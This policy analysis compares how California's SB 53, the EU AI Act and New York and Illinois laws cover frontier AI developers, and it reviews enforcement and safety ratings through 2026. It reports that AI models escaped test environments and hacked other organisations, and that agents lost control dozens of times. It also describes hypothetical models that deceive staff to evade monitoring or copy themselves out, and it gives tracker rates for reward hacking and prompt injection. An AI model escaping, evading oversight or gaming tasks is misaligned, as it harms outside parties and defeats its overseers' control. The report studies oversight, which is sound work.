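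The Image 3.0 licence gives no reason for the exclusion. The AI Act alone doesn't explain it, because the UK has no equivalent law. The UK's privacy law closely resembles the EU's, so privacy is a plausible reason, but Tencent may have been worried about copyright or may just have been cautious.

Both companies released models on more open terms in the summer of 2026. Tencent previewed its Hy3 language model in April with geographical restrictions, which VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* says hindered its adoption. *tencent/Hy3* (Willison, 2026) reports that the full model came out on 6 July under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants rights worldwide. Tencent (2026) says developers anywhere can download and use it.

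The change may leave Tencent with few duties in Europe. Hy3 has 21 billion active parameters, so Tencent would have needed about 79 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than twice what DeepSeek reports for V4-Pro. If Tencent used fewer, Hy3 probably qualifies for the open-source exemption, which the restricted preview would not have. Tencent would then need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk.

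Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, on 10 August. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that it too has an Apache 2.0 licence. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, chief executive of the open-source group OpenUK, as calling the new models "markedly different from Llama" in their licensing. Saini describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals.

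Meta dropped its restriction on offering multimodal models in Europe only eight days after the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. The timing suggests that the Act was not the main reason for the restriction. But Muse Glimmer is a small model, and Meta might still withhold one large enough to trigger the Act's heaviest duties.

### Whether a licence keeps weights out of Europe

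Meta backed up its licence with a technical barrier. When the multimodal Llama 3.2 models came out, Durner found that their Hugging Face pages blocked downloads from the EU (*Multi-modal Llama EU availability*). A block like this stops casual users, but someone more determined can use a virtual private network to appear to be in another country, or find a copy that someone else has posted.

Tencent may have relied on the licence alone for some models. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* page links to the weights of a Hunyuan text model on Hugging Face, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Europeans could download them. In the forum post *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan asks whether the licence lets someone in the EU publish videos made with Tencent's model, and mentions a rumour that another user had taken a video down because of it.

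One forum post is weak evidence, but a licence probably deters conscientious hobbyists and companies with lawyers. It is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack, because that person is already prepared to break much more serious laws.

It is also unclear whether a licence alone is legally enough to keep a model off the EU market. The Commission counts posting weights for download in the EU as placing a model on the market, but it also lets developers exclude the EU. It doesn't explain what happens when a licence forbids Europeans to use weights they can still download. A developer would be safest excluding the EU in the licence and blocking downloads from there.

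### Leaving an American state

SB 53 has no equivalent exemption for models withheld from California, because its text has no territorial limit. A Texas company that blocked every Californian would still have to publish a transparency report when it sold access to a customer in Ohio, unless a court decided that California couldn't regulate the sale.

New York's territorial limit makes its law easier to avoid, at least in theory. A developer would have to refuse New York customers, run no copies on servers there and have nobody in the state work on the model. It might also have to prevent customers elsewhere from using the model to serve New Yorkers. An open-weight developer couldn't do any of this reliably, since anyone in New York could run a copy.

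| Law | Would refusing local customers end the duties? | What the developer would still owe |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the developer also clearly excluded the EU from other companies' use of the model | Nothing for that model |
| New York | Perhaps, if it also stopped developing and running the model in the state | Nothing, if it succeeded |
| Illinois | Only the registration duty, which has a similar territorial limit | Transparency and incident reports, plus a framework and audits if it is large |
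| California | No, on the statute's wording | Everything it owed before |

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs nearby. A developer that withdrew from California and New York would lose many of the country's technology companies and banks as customers. The duties it avoided would mostly be paperwork, so few companies would find leaving worthwhile.

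### Models that stay inside the company

A laboratory can also keep a model solely for its own use, perhaps to speed up its research or because, like Safe Superintelligence, it does not plan to sell anything for years. Internal use has its own risks. A model that writes a company's software may gain access to the company's servers, including the systems meant to monitor the model.

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, and giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A laboratory could therefore hire outside experts to test a model for dangerous abilities without having to publish anything about it.

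Suppose a laboratory with $20 million in annual revenue trains a model on 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only for its own research. Tests show that the model can give expert help with a biological weapon. The laboratory became a frontier developer when it started training, but it doesn't have to tell California about the model or the test results. Because its revenue is so low, it is also exempt from publishing a framework or reporting on internal risks.

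The laboratory has to tell the state about the model only if a critical safety incident occurs. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use, so legislators expected some incidents before release. But the definition of a critical safety incident would leave out many events that outsiders might want to know about.

| What happens at the laboratory | Does it have to report under SB 53? |
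|---|---|
| Tests show that the model can help make a biological weapon | No |
| Someone steals the weights, but nobody is hurt | No |
| The model copies itself to an outside server, and nobody is hurt | Only if it deceived the laboratory to get round its controls, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
| During ordinary work, the model deceives staff to get round monitoring, which shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, within 15 days |
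| The laboratory loses control of the model, and someone is injured | Yes, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The laboratory could refuse to tell a journalist whether its model could help someone make a weapon, but it couldn't lie about it. The state is more likely to learn about the model from a safety researcher who relies on SB 53's whistleblower protections.

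A large frontier developer must cover internal use in both its published framework and its confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Critics could therefore check whether the company had promised to test an internal model, but the act doesn't require it to publish any results until it releases the model.

EU law covers some internal use of models, but coverage doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. But the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) lists such internal use among the ways a company can become a provider.

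A company would probably be covered if it used an unreleased model to choose between job applicants in Dublin or to run essential parts of a service sold in Europe. A laboratory that used the same model only to design better AI models probably wouldn't be, even if that work carried greater risks. The distinction could become hard to apply if engineers relied on the model to write and repair the code for a European product, because the model might at some point become essential to providing that product.

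The European Commission should learn about a model intended for release in Europe much earlier than California would. The law firm Steptoe notes that a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. The provider is supposed to estimate the model's training compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission and must report the figure to two significant digits. The Commission also expects providers to assess systemic risks from the start of that run, so a long period of internal use before release doesn't postpone those duties.

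A laboratory with no plans to enter the EU isn't a provider and doesn't have to notify anyone there. It could train a model, use it internally for a year without the assessments that the Commission expects, and then decide to sell it in Europe. It would have to comply before the launch, but regulators would find it hard to prove that the laboratory had intended to enter Europe all along.

### Whether withdrawal protects the public

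Keeping a model out of a market can protect people there from the harms of using it. A chatbot that Europeans can't open doesn't collect their messages or give them bad medical advice. The prospect of losing customers may also persuade a developer to change its product, which gives a regulator influence over companies it could never fine. These are reasonable arguments for market rules that protect privacy or consumers.

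The defence is much weaker for the catastrophic harms that frontier AI laws address. Someone abroad can use a model to attack a hospital in Europe, and a disease released elsewhere can spread to Europe. Withdrawal makes a closed model harder for a local criminal to use, but has much less effect on access to an open-weight one. It does nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control abroad.

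Withdrawing a model from the EU market can even make Europeans slightly less safe. The Commission no longer receives a notification or incident reports about the model, or the safety report that signatories of the Code of Practice must submit before placing a systemic-risk model on the market. European companies also lose a tool for defending themselves. A bank in Frankfurt couldn't use the model to find weaknesses in its own software, while an attacker elsewhere could use it to look for them.

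For these harms, basing duties on training, as California does, makes more sense than basing them on where a developer sells the model, though it doesn't make the duties easier to enforce abroad.

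## How evenly the laws bind the developers they cover

SB 53 can place very different obligations on two large frontier developers. Both must publish a frontier AI framework covering the same ten subjects, but each decides what to promise. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the penalty clause applies to a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be penalized for breaking.

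### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

Suppose companies A and B each find that its new model can give expert help with a biological weapon, which crosses the danger threshold in each company's framework. Company A has promised not to release such a model until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work. Company B has promised only to consider further safeguards. Both hold a meeting, decide their existing safeguards are good enough, and release their models the next day. Company A has broken the law and could owe up to $1 million. Company B has kept its promise and owes nothing, provided it reports its test results honestly.

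The models are equally dangerous, but the state can penalize only the company that made the stronger promise. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Some customers and employees may prefer a company with a strict framework, but the act itself doesn't reward strictness.

A company can also weaken a promise before breaking it. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a changed framework and a justification. Read literally, the law would let Company A drop its promise on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change a few weeks later. A court might reject that reading, and the transparency report due at release could reveal the change sooner.

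OpenAI has published two frameworks that differ on loss of control, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article relaying Fortune's reporting. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, calls for rating each new model from one to three on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, on harmful manipulation, and on loss of control. The rating determines which safeguards OpenAI has committed to apply. The company's Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies.

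The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. It says OpenAI published none of the promised ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. The company denies breaking the law. It says the Preparedness Framework is still its basis for managing the gravest risks, and that a newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements.

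The dispute depends partly on which document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. If it is the newer one and OpenAI never rated its models for loss of control, the company failed to follow its own framework. If OpenAI rated them but did not publish the results, it may still have broken the separate duty to summarize its assessments at release. But if only the Preparedness Framework counts, OpenAI never promised a rating for loss of control. The Attorney General could then argue that the framework was inadequate, since SB 53 requires a framework to cover models that evade oversight during internal use. That case would be harder to make because the act specifies so little about what a company must write on the subject.

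### Whether the law should set a minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks the main weakness of current law is that it doesn't require a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Haykel and Kimball write that no existing law or proposal does. They add that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years.

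Their criticism is accurate for the three state laws but too strong for the EU's AI Act, under which the Commission can dispute whether a company has reduced its models' risks enough. New York's original ban on models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm would also have come closer to a minimum standard.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every covered developer's framework. Government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Illinois's audits will check only the first. ARI's proposal would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A well-funded laboratory with no customers could therefore have the same duties as Google.

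Defenders of the state laws reply that disclosure has to come before standards, because nobody can write sensible minimum standards without knowing what companies do now and which precautions work. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature similarly described the law's purpose as building a "robust and transparent evidence environment" for policymakers. It also acknowledged that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, so it didn't claim that transparency was enough.

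Trade groups made a related argument against Illinois's audits. The Computer and Communications Industry Association objected that the state had no standards or qualified evaluators for them, according to the law firm Akerman, which was writing before the governor signed the bill. The association wanted Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. The chief executive of Chamber of Progress, another trade group, called the plan "all liability and no standards". ARI also sees the lack of standards as a problem, but it wants the government to write them, while the trade groups wanted to delay the audits.

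The argument for requiring disclosure first was strong in 2025, when few companies had to disclose anything. It is a weaker reason to leave SB 53 as it is, because the law has no second step. Its yearly review covers the definitions of who must comply, and nobody has to assess whether the published frameworks are adequate. ARI's plan also starts with disclosure, since its regulator would use companies' published commitments and examination results to update the standards. The two sides could agree that disclosure comes first and still disagree about whether to schedule the second step now.

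### Voluntary commitments in Europe and Washington

The EU's Code of Practice makes the AI Act's general duties more specific, but only for companies that sign it. As of September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among them. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any chapter, and the leading Chinese developers haven't signed either.

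Developers that refuse the Code keep all their duties under the Act. Meta has the same duties as Google for any systemic-risk model it places on the EU market, and the Commission can fine it under the same rules. xAI must still document its models and respect EU copyright law.

Refusing to sign the Code changes how a company shows that it complies. A signatory can point to the Code's measures, while Meta has to explain its own and persuade the Commission that they are adequate. The Commission warned in its July 2025 guidelines that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information, because regulators will know less about how they comply. Refusal also leaves critics with fewer commitments to check, such as signatories' obligation to send the Commission a safety report before release.

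On 29 September 2026, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) made a different set of voluntary promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence and Mistral did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force because it is voluntary and Congress has passed no statute that penalises breaking it. A company that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord might still face a lawsuit for deception, depending on consumer law.

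### What the maximum penalties cost

A fixed maximum penalty takes a much smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a small one's. SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. The larger company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. New York and Illinois allow $3 million for a repeat violation, which the same company takes in about every 79 minutes.

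The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover for any company with turnover above €500 million. Below that, the maximum is a flat €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. The table lists California's amounts in dollars and the EU's in euros.

| Annual revenue | California's maximum per violation | Share of revenue | EU maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
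| 100 million | None | None | 15 million | 15% |
| Just over 500 million | 1 million | 0.2% | 15 million | 3% |
| 5 billion | 1 million | 0.02% | 150 million | 3% |
| 20 billion | 1 million | 0.005% | 600 million | 3% |

California would have to prove 600 separate violations, each with the maximum penalty, to collect $600 million from the largest company in the table. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If a company releases a model without running a test it promised, then describes the test as done in its transparency report, the state might claim one violation for skipping the test and another for the false statement. It is harder to see how the state could claim hundreds.

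These penalties are maximums, and regulators rarely start with them. A company may lose more from the publicity than from the penalty, especially if customers or investors chose it for its safety record. But publicity depends on someone discovering the violation, and the largest companies can most easily treat a $1 million penalty as a cost of doing business.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

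As of December 2026, no public record shows California seeking or collecting a penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI had led to no announced finding either way. New York and Illinois have no enforcement record yet because their laws impose no duties before 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties start in 2028.

SB 53 didn't apply to the most prominent safety failure of its first year. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI, which had opposed the act, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition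 covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, so it might not cover a model that escaped and only ran up someone else's computing bill.

*Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that in September the California Attorney General's team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but on 16 November Bonta sued only OpenAI. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. The second accusation resembles the duty in SB 53, and a breach of that duty could in principle support a claim under the unfair competition law.

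IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The suit names two OpenAI entities, so a violation by both would cost $5,000, and 200 such violations would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. But the older laws behind the suit offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims.

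OpenAI objects that California is singling it out. Its spokesperson says that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Frontier AI laws were supposed to end this kind of complaint, but a prosecutor with limited staff still has to choose whom to sue. Attorney General Rob Bonta had reasons to choose OpenAI. The company had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and he alleges that it withheld details of those incidents. His office says the full scope of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Without comparable figures from other laboratories, though, outsiders can't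 tell whether OpenAI loses control of its models more often or has just admitted more.

Four advocacy groups sued more developers in a separate lawsuit that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, so the groups also rely on the unfair competition law. That law has no compute or revenue threshold, so a similar suit could target a developer that the frontier laws leave out. But a lawsuit usually comes after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't require every developer to publish a framework beforehand. Akerman considers it an open question whether private groups could use a breach of Illinois's new act to support a consumer-protection claim.

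The European Commission has started using its powers more broadly. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the regulator. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Arab48 reports that they included Chinese companies.

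A request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Commission prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. A company that cooperates may settle a problem without the public hearing of it. This could be a sensible way to get faster improvements, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the Commission treats companies alike.

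On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said other companies had also had incidents, but mentioned follow-up questions only to these two. The Commission was still analysing the replies to its August requests, and no fine or formal investigation of a developer under these rules had become public by December.

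## Which developers critics still have to watch

Any list of who is covered has gaps, because most developers keep their training compute private. In the table below, "full" means every duty that a state law places on a large frontier developer, and "heaviest" means the EU's duties for systemic-risk models. "Est." marks an answer that depends on an outside estimate of compute. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, so until then the state column covers only California.

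| Developer | Duties in the US states | Duties in the EU | Published safety framework | Practical enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full (est.) | Heaviest (est.) | Yes | High in both |
| Anthropic | Full (est.) | Heaviest (est.) | Yes | High in both |
| Google | Probably full; compute undisclosed | Heaviest (est.) | Yes | High in both |
| xAI | Full (est.) | Heaviest (est.) | Yes | High in both |
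| Meta | Probably full; compute undisclosed | Heaviest for any model above 10^25 FLOP that it offers there | Yes | High in both |
| Mistral | None (est.) | Heaviest (est.) | No | High in the EU |
| Microsoft | Unknown; full if it has crossed 10^26 FLOP | At least basic; heaviest unknown | Yes | High in both |
| Amazon | Unknown; full if it has crossed 10^26 FLOP | At least basic; heaviest unknown | Yes | High in both |
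| Nvidia | Unknown; full if it has crossed 10^26 FLOP | Basic, perhaps reduced for open models; heaviest unknown | Yes | High in both |
| Alibaba | None (est.) | Probably heaviest (est.) | No | Moderate in the EU, where it has sales and property |
| Moonshot | None (est.) | Probably heaviest (est.) | Unknown | Low |
| Z.ai | None (est.) | Probably heaviest for at least one model (est.) | No | Low, except through American cloud hosts |
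| DeepSeek | None (est.) | Basic, perhaps reduced; heaviest possible | No | Low |
| Xiaomi | None (est.) | Basic, perhaps reduced; heaviest unknown | Unknown | Moderate in the EU, where it sells phones |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown; basic at most in 2026 | None until it enters the market | Unknown | Low, because state fines apply only to large developers |
| Thinking Machines | Unknown; basic at most in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Low, for the same reason |
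| Reflection AI | Unknown; basic at most while independent | Unknown | Unknown | Low, for the same reason |

### Four groups of developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI probably have the full U.S. state duties and the EU's heaviest ones, and American and European regulators can reach their staff and money. The evidence on compute is best for xAI. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts also put a recent OpenAI model above 10^26 FLOP, and they expected other major laboratories to cross that threshold soon. Mistral is also covered and reachable in Europe but has no known duties in the American states.

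Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai probably have the EU's heaviest duties. The Commission would struggle to collect a fine from Moonshot or Z.ai, but Alibaba has more to lose in Europe.

DeepSeek and Xiaomi are **lightly covered**, with some EU duties and, on current estimates, no state ones. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are in this group only provisionally, because a single training run above 10^26 FLOP would give any of them the full state duties. One recent model, Microsoft-Decision-1, is certainly too small. The newsletter writer Zvi notes in *AI #190* that it is based on a 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, and a model that size would need almost two quadrillion training tokens to reach the threshold. But Microsoft may have trained something much larger. New York's public list of registered developers should settle the question for all three companies in 2027.

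As far as anyone can tell, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI have no state duties. Even if one of them has secretly crossed the compute threshold, it has only the basic ones. Reflection's position may soon change. Zvi reported in October 2026 that Nvidia was to buy it, and Nvidia's revenue would then count as Reflection's. Reflection would have the full duties as soon as it began training a frontier model.

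### What outside ratings find

A company's legal duties, and whether it meets them, are not enough to show how careful it is. The broadest attempt to compare developers' conduct is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 indicators in six areas. They used company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that they sent to each company. Seven outside experts then gave the companies grades from A to F in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

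The table gives the overall scores and the scores for two of the six areas. "Safety frameworks" covers what a company has written about managing risk. "Current harms" covers its models' results on safety tests, how well it protects users, and its record of incidents and military work.

| Developer | State duties | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
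| Anthropic | Full | 2.66 | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | Full | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Probably full | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | Probably full | 1.32 | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | None | 0.88 | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba | None | 0.87 | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | Full | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | None | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | None | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five developers with state duties average 1.78, and the four without average 0.64. Only those five have published a safety framework. But SB 53 probably explains little of this difference. It had been in force for only five months when the institute stopped collecting evidence, and the three leaders had also led the previous edition. Meta and xAI have both been subject to the law since January, and in that time Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

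The gap also shrinks when the grades depend less on documents. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms. This was partly because Alibaba had good test results, and partly because reviewers marked Meta down over children's safety and xAI over sexual images of real people, including minors.

The institute chose companies for its index mainly from a public leaderboard in April, and left out Moonshot, Xiaomi, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and all three laboratories with little revenue. The index, which is the best-known rating, therefore omits several of the developers that the laws cover least.

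### Whether the ratings mainly reward disclosure

The most serious objection to the index is that a company can raise its score by publishing more, whether or not its models become safer. Ten of the 37 indicators measure information sharing, including one for whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and finds it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat a lack of information. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

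Mistral complained instead that the institute's framework doesn't suit its approach of developing open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The complaint has some merit for safeguards that depend on control after release, but a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy. Mistral's models also did badly on safety tests, which don't depend on the company's paperwork. Mistral may have written a framework for the Commission that the public hasn't seen. If so, publishing it would answer part of the criticism.

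Willingness to help raters is also an imperfect sign of care. Seven companies, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The Stanford team had to write the reports for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Midjourney and Anthropic, yet Anthropic led the Future of Life Institute's index seven months later.

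Testing models directly avoids much of this problem. In late 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave as agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results for "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, and "prompt injection", in which a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file.

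| Model | Developer | Failure tested | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Reward hacking | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Reward hacking | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Reward hacking | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Reward hacking | 62.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | 94.3% |

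Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also had some of the worst results for reward hacking. That supports the worry about developers outside the state laws, but the results for xAI and Google show that covered developers can do very badly too. Google's results also depend heavily on the model and the test. The tracker is also limited, because a model that cheats at a coding task isn't necessarily able to cause a catastrophe. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes, although it has developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia.

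US government testers found a similar weakness in 2025. Singer and Phillips-Robins report that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack or talk out of their safeguards than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The results are fairly consistent across these tests. OpenAI and Anthropic do best on most measures, and DeepSeek does badly on both the documents and the tests. Meta, xAI and Google can't claim that legal coverage has made them reliably safer than the Chinese developers.

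### The case for pressing uncovered developers

Critics can't investigate every developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Journalists and campaigners also have limited time, so it matters which developers they investigate.

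One answer is that critics should concentrate on the developers that no regulator is pressing. Another complaint about OpenAI would be one of many. California has sued the company, and the European Commission has questioned it. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued it in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. A careful investigation of Xiaomi's or Moonshot's testing, by contrast, might be the first. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no case in which outsiders had tested a Chinese system before its release.

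Models from the uncovered developers are also widely reused. Alibaba's Qwen family has passed one billion downloads and is the basis for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think reasoning model on Qwen, and Singapore moved its national SEA-LION model to a Qwen base. A weakness in Alibaba's safeguards could therefore appear in products whose users have never heard of Qwen.

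This argument makes a stronger case that these companies are neglected than that watching them is urgent. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by several months, so a new dangerous ability will usually appear first at a company the laws already cover. The argument also depends on the neglected companies responding to criticism. DeepSeek ignored the institute's survey, and there is little sign that another failing grade would drive away customers who chose its models for their price.

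### The case for pressing the leaders

The opposite answer is that critics should watch the companies with the most capable systems, whatever the law already requires of them. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for less than $50 a run. Anthropic released a version with safeguards in June, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access. No Chinese model has caused as much alarm about what it could do by itself.

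People who favour this answer also point out that the known 2026 incidents in which agents entered outside systems involved OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The fullest public accounts concern OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times reports that in summer 2026 each company disclosed that models had escaped secure test environments and hacked other organisations.

Critics still have to watch these companies despite the law. SB 53 covers OpenAI as a company but didn't cover the Hugging Face hack. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, considers that a mistake. The act also can't stop a company from lowering its standards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models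 became too dangerous. A state can penalize a company for breaking its current framework, but probably only critics will hold it to an earlier one.

The incidents are weaker evidence than they look, because companies that disclose more also appear to fail more. Suppose two laboratories each lose control of an agent 20 times in a year, but one publishes 15 cases and the other publishes one. Anyone who counted news stories would think the first laboratory was 15 times as dangerous. Brundage and colleagues warn that media backlash to incident reports could encourage developers to hide important safety information.

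Incidents also happen at developers the state laws don't cover. The institute's reviewers considered a case at Alibaba in which an agent acted without permission, and they credited the company with handling it properly. Nobody knows how many similar cases DeepSeek, Moonshot or Xiaomi have had. Still, differences in disclosure probably don't explain the whole pattern. Breaking into another organisation's servers takes considerable skill, and companies that run large cyber tests with the most capable agents have more chances for one to escape. So the incidents are good evidence that the leaders' systems need watching, but they give little reason to think that other developers' systems don't.

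Critics can avoid making the bias worse by asking every developer how many incidents it had, how much testing it ran, and when it told the authorities. They can treat a refusal to answer as a finding. A company that reports ten incidents in a million test runs is easier to check than one that reports two in ten thousand, and it may also be in better control.

### The case for going where criticism works

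Third, critics could choose which companies to watch by which ones might change, whether or not the laws cover them. This favours firms with Western customers, staff and investors, who can leave, resign or sell. Anthropic gained a new group of such investors when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that protesters planned to gather at the company on the same day. Shareholders may care about safety failures that lead to lawsuits or government bans, even if they care little about catastrophic risk.

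Developers' responsiveness doesn't closely track their nationality or legal coverage. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, though it has no known state duties and no published framework. xAI has the full duties but, for the first time, didn't answer. On this evidence, a critic might have more success with Z.ai than with xAI, although answering a survey is much easier than delaying a model.

It is hard to show that criticism has changed what any of these companies do. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says its index is meant to create "reputational pressure". Meta's rise in the index fits that aim, since the company published a more detailed framework. But approaching legal deadlines could also explain the change, and reviewers linked Meta's new attitude to a change of leadership. The most closely watched companies, meanwhile, weakened their promises to pause. Public pressure may still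 have prevented something worse, though nobody can measure whether it did.

Criticizing only the developers that respond would also give companies a reason to ignore criticism, because critics would leave alone any company that refused to answer. The most responsive companies would receive most of the complaints, which could lead them to disclose less.

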